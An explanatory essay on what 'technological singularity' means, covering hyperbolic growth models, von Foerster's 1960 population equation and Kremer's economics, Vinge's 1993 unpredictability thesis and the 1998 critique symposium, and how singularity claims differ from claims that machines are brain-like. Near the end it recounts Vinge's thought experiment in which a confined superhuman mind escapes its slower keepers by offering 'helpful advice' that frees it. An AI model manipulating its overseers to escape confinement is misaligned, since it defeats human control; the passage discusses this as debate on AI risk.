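# What "singularity" means in talk of technological change, and how it differs from the claim that scaling makes machines brain-like

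## What a singularity claim says and what a brain-likeness claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, around which technological progress, usually in artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so powerful that human life leaves its familiar course. Writers have used the word for this idea since the 1950s and have never settled on one definition. "We are in the Singularity," Elon Musk wrote on X on July 22, 2026, one of several such remarks by technology executives that Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), collected. Musk's sentence could mean any of four things:

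- Some quantity, such as computing power or population, is following a formula that reaches infinity at a definite date, and the date is now. This is a mathematical singularity.
- People can no longer foresee what happens next. Call this a prediction horizon.
- AI systems have begun to build better AI systems, which build better ones still, so that capability rises faster and faster. The usual name is an intelligence explosion.
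- The growth rate of the whole economy is jumping to a much higher level and will stay there, which is an economic singularity.

A person can believe one of these and reject the others. If world output began growing ten times faster, as economists had forecast years earlier, there would be an economic singularity but no prediction horizon. AI might improve AI for two years and then run out of easy improvements, without anything approaching infinity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He compared their remarks with several definitions. The fifth, which he took from an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defines the singularity as humans merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces.

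### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite or defined value. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. As x shrinks toward zero, 1/x grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. Physicists use the word for places where a theory's equations break down in the same way. For example, general relativity gives infinite density and spacetime curvature at the centre of a black hole.

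A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary some distance from the centre, and nobody outside it can observe what happens inside. The centre is used as a metaphor for infinite growth and the horizon as a metaphor for unpredictability, since nothing has to become infinite at the horizon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the horizon metaphor in comments that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), saying that someone falling into a black hole would glide over the horizon while everything still seemed the same.

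The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change appears to draw on mathematics more than on black holes. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir written after von Neumann's death in 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to. "Essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function behaves more wildly than 1/x does near zero. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as a sort of "analytic continuation", another term from the same branch of mathematics. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), think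 that black holes did more than mathematics to make the word appealing, which may be true of later writers but fits Ulam's use badly.

The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words. It is unknown which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The sentence gives no date or measurable quantity and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam remembered most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War as amazingly correct, but his fear of another calamity soon after it as wrong.

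### Quantity, growth and break

Ulam's sentence already has the two features that Eden and colleagues find in every account of a technological singularity: something accelerates, and a discontinuity in human history follows. They treat the pair as necessary and sufficient. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the same material into three parts, which are useful for testing any announcement of a singularity: the quantity that is growing, the kind of growth, and the break in history that the growth will bring about.

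Different writers have taken the growing quantity to be computations per second per dollar, economic output, the density of energy flow, or intelligence. The choice matters because only some of these have units and records. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion that applies to machines. But he responds to a claim that the intelligence of AI systems grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years by asking, reasonably, what "intelligence" would have to mean for that number to be both true and useful to the argument.

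The break has to be large. Thorstad quotes advocates who mean machines two or three orders of magnitude above human intelligence, or as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Acceleration alone is not enough, so the physicist Eric Chaisson can accept it and still reject the singularity. According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Chaisson agrees that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will emerge, but denies that the next step matters more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier ones did.

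In that 2016 report, Eden added superintelligence (minds far beyond the human range) to the definition as a third characteristic, and a footnote explains that the earlier version had left it implied. If read strictly, the new definition excludes claims about population or economic output alone, although Eden lists economic growth among the accelerating quantities. The looser test, without superintelligence, is better for comparing claims. It also helps identify what a claim leaves out. For example, someone who means only that the future has become unforeseeable has named a break but not a quantity that is accelerating.

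### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The table compares three kinds of growth, with each quantity starting at 1. The linear quantity adds 1 every year, the exponential one doubles every two years, and the hyperbolic one equals 20/(20 − t) after t years.

| Year t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^(t/2) | Hyperbolic: 20/(20 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | 2 |
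| 15 | 16 | 181 | 4 |
| 19 | 20 | 724 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 20.9 | 989 | 200 |
| 19.99 | 20.99 | 1,020 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,024 | no value |

For nineteen years the hyperbola is the dullest of the three. It overtakes the exponential only about a week before year 20, and at year 20 the formula divides by zero. The doubling times explain this. The hyperbolic quantity takes ten years to double once, then five, then two and a half, each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. (Beyond year 20 the formula gives negative numbers, so it is no guide to what comes afterwards.)

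Exponential growth has no such date. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so at one doubling every two years a thousandfold increase takes 20 years, as Thorstad notes, and the next thousandfold takes another 20. At 2 percent a year, it takes almost 350 years. No year on the curve is special, because the point where it seems to turn sharply upward moves when one rescales the vertical axis. Thorstad adds that whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on the measure, because the yearly increase keeps rising while the percentage increase stays the same. For this reason, most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume something faster. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

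One equation covers both kinds of growth. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), discusses it as a model of knowledge:

$X' = g X^{\varphi}$

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it increases, g is a positive constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If φ is above 1, then X, starting from X₀, reaches infinity at the finite date

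$T = 1 / [(\varphi - 1)\, g\, X_0^{\varphi - 1}]$

The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2 and g = 1/20, so T is 20 years. If φ were 1.01 and everything else stayed the same, T would be 2,000 years. So "φ is above 1" is a weaker finding than it sounds, and real data will rarely be precise enough to distinguish 1.01 from 0.99.

Shrinking doubling times alone do not establish a singular date, because growth can be faster than exponential and still stay finite on every date. One model that Sandberg reviews, $X' = (1 + \log X)X$, behaves this way. Squaring the logarithm makes X become infinite at a finite date. The solution is then $e^{\tan t}$, which has an essential singularity in the strict sense.

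Some economists choose their equations so as to rule out infinite knowledge. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, since an infinity need not refute the model that contains it. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists treat them as marks of where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a growth model could fit centuries of data and fail only near the date of the singularity, when some factor it omits becomes important. This argument is fair, but anyone who makes it is now predicting an unspecified change of regime instead of an infinity. That prediction needs its own evidence, because curves that rise steeply often flatten. Thorstad's example is world population, which would become infinite in 2026 according to a well-known equation from 1960.

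A break in history may not require acceleration, since steady growth could cause one by crossing a threshold. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises from far below it at a steady rate. People notice little for a long time, until machine intelligence passes through the fairly narrow human range and keeps rising.

### Three schools and nine definitions

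The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The best-known advocate of the accelerating change school is Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the near future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. The event horizon school is associated with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable, because we would have to be as smart as they are to know what they will do. The intelligence explosion school goes back to the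 statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Its core claim is that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong event horizon, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress leaves the old curve once faster minds are doing the work. Yudkowsky says that all three strong claims tend to conflict, but he does not explain how the event horizon conflicts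 with the explosion. That conflict is the mildest of the three, because someone can expect intelligence to shoot up to physical limits and still have no idea what the resulting minds will do. The two claims conflict only because the strong event horizon holds that the future is "absolutely" unpredictable, while the rise in intelligence is itself a prediction.

Yudkowsky also credits Vinge with coining the term, which overlooks Ulam's memoir.

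Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. He agrees that these three are the major groupings, but his list also includes technology that speeds up the making of better technology without any smarter minds, simply the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, and a crisis that comes when an increasingly interconnected world becomes unstable. The last two meanings on his list are nearly opposites. One is infinite progress in finite time, which few if any people think plausible, and the other is the inflexion point, when change is fastest and after which progress slows down. Two people could agree that "the singularity" is coming in 2040 but disagree about whether progress will slow down afterwards. Yudkowsky had already rejected the inflexion point as a definition because it contains no argument.

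None of Sandberg's nine entries is devoted to the economic sense. He files the economist Robin Hanson's account, in which the world economy has jumped between growth eras such as farming and industry, under accelerating change, a shift of organisation and the inflexion point. The economic sense deserves separate treatment because statisticians measure output, while there is no agreed unit of machine intelligence, so the economic claim can be checked in a way that the others cannot. Thorstad also treats it separately. He thinks that the claim about self-improving intelligence is false, and that the weaker economic claims are contentious but merit serious consideration.

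### What "brain-like" can mean

People who talk about the singularity often make another kind of claim in the same breath, about what machines are like. It is that scaling, which means increasing computing power, network size or training data while leaving the basic design alone, will yield something like a brain. "Like a brain" has at least five meanings:

- The hardware performs as many operations per second as some estimate for the human brain. This is brain-equivalent computing, and it puts no condition on the software.
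- The program simulates the brain's structure, its neurons and the connections between them. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a computer model copied from a scan of one particular brain and meant to behave as that brain does.
- The network's internal activity resembles recorded brain activity when both receive the same picture or sentence. Researchers call a measured resemblance of this sort brain alignment.
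- The machine can do what a person can do.
- The machine is conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it.

Specialists have not settled the matter either. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, write that their own field, which uses AI systems as models of the brain, has no clear criteria for when a model counts as "brain-like". Matching behaviour is too weak for them, because different internal processes can produce the same output. They propose to measure how much the recorded activity of one animal differs from that of another, then how much the model's activity differs from each animal's. A model passes if a statistical test cannot tell the two sets of differences apart and the model's are not systematically larger. For a model of the whole organism they require matching behaviour as well. (One weakness is that passing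 depends partly on failing to find a difference, and with only a few animals that is easy.)

By this kind of measure, how brain-like a model is depends on the part of the brain. In the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the macaque brain, the reviewed models reach about 90 percent of the agreement between one animal and another. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models fall far short of that agreement. A model can also be more brain-like in one of the five senses and less so in another. Networks of artificial neurons that fire in spikes, as real neurons do, are closer to the brain in structure than ordinary networks, but they often predict its activity less well. Researchers generally do not count a model with superhuman abilities as brain-like, because those abilities distinguish it from a brain. By that standard, a superintelligence at the end of an intelligence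 explosion would not be brain-like either.

A singularity claim concerns a rate of change or a turn in the course of events, while a brain-likeness claim concerns what a machine is. They need different evidence. Showing that growth is speeding up requires measurements from at least three dates, because two dates give only one growth rate. One can show that a machine resembles a brain by comparing the two at a single point in time. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a perfect emulation of a human brain that ran a thousand times slower than the brain itself would be extremely brain-like but would not speed anything up.

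Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability in every area) had effectively arrived, Shivam reports. Later that year, according to The Week, he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI together as "made up". These statements are consistent, because human-level ability implies neither runaway growth nor consciousness. But the singularity and machine consciousness are separate questions, so a reason to doubt one is not necessarily a reason to doubt the other.

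The two claims are hardest to separate when machine ability equals human ability. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "strong" singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, from a "weak" one, in which it exceeds human intelligence. The weak version requires only that a machine reach that level, regardless of how fast it gets there or what follows. The paper argues that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it. That is true of kinds defined by a threshold of intelligence, since intelligence approaching infinity would pass every threshold, but not of kinds defined by consciousness or resemblance to a brain.

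Many accounts connect the two kinds of claim by treating human-level ability as the trigger for runaway improvement. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) describes such ability as the main catalyst. Getting from that ability to runaway growth requires a premise about speed, cost or returns to research, which resemblance to a brain does not provide. In the economic models that Sandberg reviews, brain emulations make output grow very fast because software workers are cheap to copy, and AI workers with any other design would have the same effect.

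## Population: the equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* an equation for the world's population. It fitted estimates covering about two thousand years and became infinite in late 2026, on a day they named as Friday 13 November. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

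The press treated the date lightly. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) compared it with the Maya calendar scare of 2012. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Weltuntergang am 13. November?* (2026) reported that a social scientist who remembered the date from the original story had planned a conference on the end of the world for that day. Cuthbertson's *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why* (2026) discussed the forecast alongside current warnings about AI, although the equation describes only human population.

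Time (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to where accelerating growth leads. He did not expect infinitely many people. But the data and the fit were serious, so the forecast's failure deserves an explanation.

### From births and deaths to infinity

If each person has on average γ children a year and dies at a rate θ, the population N changes at the rate

$dN/dt = (\gamma - \theta)N = aN$

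The authors called *a* the "productivity" of the individual. If *a* is constant, the population *N* grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The population then levels off, as fruit flies in a bottle do.

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until in the extreme case the whole species acts as one player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better protection from hazards and better living conditions, so a should rise with N. They tried a weak dependence, $a = a_0 N^{1/k}$, which turns the first equation into

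$dN/dt = a_0 N^{1 + 1/k}$

This is the knowledge equation from the previous section with people in place of knowledge. The exponent is above 1 for any positive k, so growth is hyperbolic. Dividing both sides by $N^{1+1/k}$ and integrating gives

$N^{-1/k} = (a_0/k)(t_0 - t)$

where t₀ is a constant that depends on the starting population. The left side shrinks in a straight line and reaches zero at t₀, which is another way of saying that N becomes infinite there. Rearranged, the formula is

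$N = K/(t_0 - t)^k$, with $K = (k/a_0)^k$

K is the population one year before $t_0$. The population doubles whenever the time remaining shrinks by a factor of $2^{1/k}$, so the doubling time is $(1 - 2^{-1/k})(t_0 - t)$. For k near 1, that is about half the time remaining.

### The fit, and what happened next

The paper uses 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, excluding apparent copies of other estimates. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ people and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The typical deviation was about 7 percent.

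The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but with an error of five and a half years either way, the exact day was a joke. According to a Science news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), the New York Times reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. 13 November was also his birthday. The range extends to 2032, but the forecast fails even for that date, because with K and k unchanged, a curve that reached infinity in spring 2032 would require about 33 billion people now.

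The table compares the formula's population figures with later estimates, both in billions. The estimates up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), an economist's study of the same pattern.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
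| mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| start of 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The first rows show how uncertain the population figures are for the early part of the "two thousand years". For the year 1, the scholars' estimates that Kremer reprints range from 133 million to about 300 million, all above the formula's 95 million. So the 7 percent measures how well the formula agrees with the estimates von Foerster had, not with the true population.

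The later rows bear on a claim, repeated in much of the 2026 coverage, that the forecast held up until about 1993. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) adds that in the 1970s and 1980s it did better than many demographers' projections. The claim is roughly right about totals, although the actual population was above the curve for all that time, by 12 percent in 1980, until the curve overtook it around 1993. The failure is visible earlier in the growth rates. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0 percent a year, while the formula gives 1.6. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9. In the 1980s actual growth slipped to 1.8 percent while the formula's rose to 2.4. The total still looked right for more than a decade only because the population was already above the curve when its growth fell behind.

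### Kremer's version: more people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger population grows faster. Kremer derived this link from two older ideas in economics. One is Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population, because when income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back. The other is that technology is "nonrival", which means an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them.

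With the amount of land fixed, let output be $A p^{\alpha}$, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is between 0 and 1. Income per person is then $A p^{\alpha - 1}$. If Malthus is right and this stays constant, p must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. Inventions make A grow at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two gives

$(dp/dt)/p = \frac{g}{1 - \alpha}\, p$

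which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer notes that it would produce infinite population in finite time if nothing intervened.

Kremer tested the equation on world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and near zero when population was near zero, as the equation requires. Von Foerster's fit gives almost the same number, 0.56, if k is rounded to 1. With Kremer's coefficient and the 1990 population of 5.33 billion as a starting point, the equation reaches infinity in late 2025.

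Two series that both rise over time will often correlate, so his other test is more interesting. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' technological ranking matched their ranking by land area, with the Old World first and Tasmania last among those still inhabited. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 120.

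That is good evidence that population size matters, but it comes from only five regions, which differed in many ways besides size. The model also fits the population densities poorly. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer has to make the effect of population on growth about six times as large as it is in his world data. The model then gives the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, against an estimate of 0.36. He suggests that bad data for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality explain part of the mismatch, and concedes that the simple equations may also contribute to it.

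### Why growth slowed

World population growth peaked at roughly 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and the birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science.

Demographers had objected from the start. One of their arguments was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true, but the formula does not break that limit until the spring of 2025, when it gives about 120 billion people, so the argument does little to explain what went wrong by the 1990s. According to Slashdot's excerpt, Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability",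 but it took some thirty years for the population totals to show that the forecast was unreliable.

The economic demographer Dean Spears gave Popular Science a better argument. Population had grown quickly mainly because sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease reduced child deaths, not because parents were having many more children. In the first equation above, *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate, so falling deaths can raise *a* no higher than the birth rate. If births stayed at 4 percent of the population a year and nobody died, the population would grow by 4 percent a year, but the formula requires faster growth than that from about 2002. Only rising fertility could have kept population on the curve, and families had fewer children once most of them survived.

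Population growth slowed while people were getting richer, so shortage is a poor explanation for the slowdown, although *End of the world in 2026?*, a short mathematical exposition of the model, attributes the model's failure to the missing assumption of finite resources. In Kremer's fuller model, population can grow only so fast while invention keeps speeding up, so technology eventually outruns population and income per person rises. At low incomes, extra money means more surviving children, but at high incomes it means fewer births, partly because parents' time has become more valuable, and so rising wealth eventually slows population growth. Kremer built the fall in fertility into the model because other studies had already found it, so the model accommodates the slowdown but did not predict it.

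Von Foerster and his colleagues had also proposed halving the birth rate. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to keep families to just above two children, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger ones. Some governments did use force, as in China's one-child policy and India's sterilisation campaign, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen anyway. Most of the fall came from schooling and paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities. The population is still growing despite the halving, since people also live longer. Cuthbertson reports that the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

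### Four percent further in time

Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their extrapolation against doubters by testing it on earlier periods. They calculated that, with the evidence available in their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, reaching the predicted date required extending the data by only 4 percent.

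The extrapolation was only four percent in time, but it was enormous in population, the quantity being forecast. The fitted curve doubles not quite five times between the year 1 and 1958. It doubles more than three further times by the start of 2020, and infinitely many times before t₀. The narrowing range of dates shows only that the curve had been steady up to 1958. The data also fixed the date less firmly than the error bar implies. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with k = 1.17, also looks reasonable by eye.

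Two thousand years of data did not make the equation's forecast reliable, because nearly all of it came from a world in which better technology meant more surviving children. It showed almost nothing about how population would change in a rich world. In an October 2026 piece in Science quoted by Slashdot, the economist Javier Birchenall drew a similar lesson about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances.

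The model had to fail at some point because it predicted an infinite population, but that prediction was a poor indication of when. The model broke down about half a century before 2026, when its doubling time was still around thirty years and nothing about the curve looked absurd.

The blogger Scott Alexander drew a different conclusion in a 2019 essay, in which he called 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He argued that the hyperbola was real and came from a loop in which more people had more ideas, more ideas produced more wealth, and more wealth fed more people. When richer people stopped having more children, the loop broke and growth became steadier instead of accelerating. He suggested that AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy machines to do research.

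The first half of this fits Kremer's account well, though the precise year makes the story look neater than it is, since Spears describes falling birth rates as a trend of decades or longer. The second half depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In Kremer's more general version, the yearly increase in A is proportional to $p^{\psi} A^{\varphi}$, where ψ measures the effect of more researchers and φ measures how much existing technology helps. Suppose machines did the research in place of people, and their number rose in proportion to A because a richer economy could buy more of them. The increase in A would then be proportional to $A^{\psi + \varphi}$, and growth would be hyperbolic again if ψ + φ were above 1. Kremer's rough values are 6/5 and 2/5, which add up to 1.6. But he derived them from the same long population record and the assumption that modern growth of 2 percent a year in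 technology and 1 percent in population is a steady state, so they are a weak basis for another forecast of infinity.

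## Vinge in 1993: a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the arrival of that intelligence "the Singularity" because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His account of the singularity has no equation, and nothing in it becomes infinite.

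The essay argues mostly by analogy, but its reasoning has three steps. The most intelligent agents of an age shape its events. Humans cannot model how agents more intelligent than themselves would act. Human forecasts therefore fail once such agents exist.

The argument depends on the second step. An entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, credits Vinge with the principle that a predictor must be at least as smart as the agent it predicts, but the 1993 essay does not state this principle. Its main analogy is with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each change has to be tested in the real world. Humans can simulate changes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals.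 This analogy supports expecting fast progress, but it hardly shows that nobody could foresee that progress.

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind, though Vinge found it hard to say exactly how. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If it would not, people may likewise be unable to reach a strongly superhuman mind's insights, however long they had. Vinge's claim that the future cannot be predicted beyond a certain point depends on strong superhumanity, because a person with enough time could in principle follow anything a faster human mind thought.

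Vinge also cited his fellow science-fiction writers, who have to work out what technology will do and had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond that wall. What writers can imagine, however, is a weak guide to what anyone can predict.

### Four routes and a range of dates

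Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces with computers might become so close that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biology might improve human intellect. A person with an improved brain could make the future as hard for others to predict as a machine could, so Vinge's limit on prediction does not depend on a brain-like machine. He thought that enhancement by computer, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely easier than creating a superhuman machine, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

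Vinge's dates do depend on a comparison with the human brain. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machine intelligence before hardware was as powerful as a brain, and he projected the steady improvement of hardware forward. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for three decades. He kept to the same range in notes from 2003, included in a reprint of the essay, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), and in his notes for a talk, Vinge's *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

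Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But several routes justify more confidence than one only if they can fail separately, and he said three of the four depended on better hardware. The 2003 notes add that the fourth did too, indirectly.

### If the hardware or the software fell short

Participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, which Vinge cites, disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

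If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work needed to improve it further. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress".

The shortfall, a factor of ten billion, is about 33 doublings, so at one doubling every two years hardware would close the gap in the late 2050s. To conclude "never", Vinge must also assume that hardware design stalls without machine designers, and it did not stall when he expected. In 2010 he noted that computers had reached petaflops speeds, a million billion operations a second, and still seemed to be on Moravec's track.

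By 2003 he considered software the strongest argument against a singularity: people might have the raw computing power and be unable to organise it. Vinge put this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". With E for the greatest effectiveness a software system can reach, H for the effectiveness of its hardware and c for a constant, it amounts to

$E = c \log H$

If H doubles every two years, E rises by c log 2 each time, so exponential growth in hardware gives only linear growth in what software can do. Vinge admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness", so nobody can test the law as it stands. Taken literally, the law implies slower progress but no upper limit, so effectiveness could still pass the human level, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. If Vinge's main argument is sound, forecasts would fail at that point too.

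### Signs of approach and signs of failure

Vinge proposed signs that could help people tell which future they were heading for. In 1993 he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment, and radical ideas to become commonplace more and more quickly. Ideas that had once taken decades to spread now seemed to him to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Five years later he added two more signs. The most effective research organisations would not run seriously short of scientists and engineers, and the builders of very large systems would turn from deterministic engineering to methods resembling biology.

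On failure, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, listed large software projects that fail, hardware demand that lags behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research.

The sign about biology has held up well. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. But all these signs concern whether superhuman intelligence is coming. None would show that the future becomes unpredictable once it arrives, which is the part of the claim that makes the singularity a horizon.

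### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this view, predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess at its level.

That is nearly right about moves (nearly, because a beginner can predict a forced one). Yet the same beginner can predict, with great confidence, that Deep Blue will win. The Elo rating system turns such predictions into numbers. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

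$S = 1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead has 0.99. The formula does not include how either side will play. As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the opponent's moves but easier to predict the result.

Vinge's essay contains a forecast of this kind. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the captive would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the captive's time, the captive would escape by giving the masters "helpful advice" that also happened to set the captive free. He does not say what the advice would be,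 and his argument works without that detail.

Chess is a favourable case, however, because everyone knows the rules and the program's goal. If nobody knows a superhuman agent's goals, we can predict from its competence only that it will probably achieve them. Much of the uncertainty then comes from not knowing the goals, and becoming more intelligent ourselves is not the only way to learn them. Nick Bostrom similarly argued in 1998 that because people will build these agents and can influence what they value, knowing the builders' values would tell us a good deal about the world that follows. He conceded that the builders might instil the wrong values by mistake, and that even if we know the agents' values, it may be hard to work out what the world would be like.

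### The 1998 symposium

Bostrom was taking part in an exchange that Robin Hanson organised to get Vinge's idea properly critiqued. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Vinge was used to hearing doubts that human-level machines were possible, but these critics mostly attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

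Hanson's own objection was the strongest. Vinge had compared humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas a creature that can think abstractly should be able to understand a higher mind at least in general terms, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition coming from processes below awareness, and that people can imagine such a creature fairly well.

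The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that physics and computer science already set limits on what any agent can do, however intelligent. Faster-than-light signalling, for example, appears impossible. Vinge agreed that some clear goals are unattainable.

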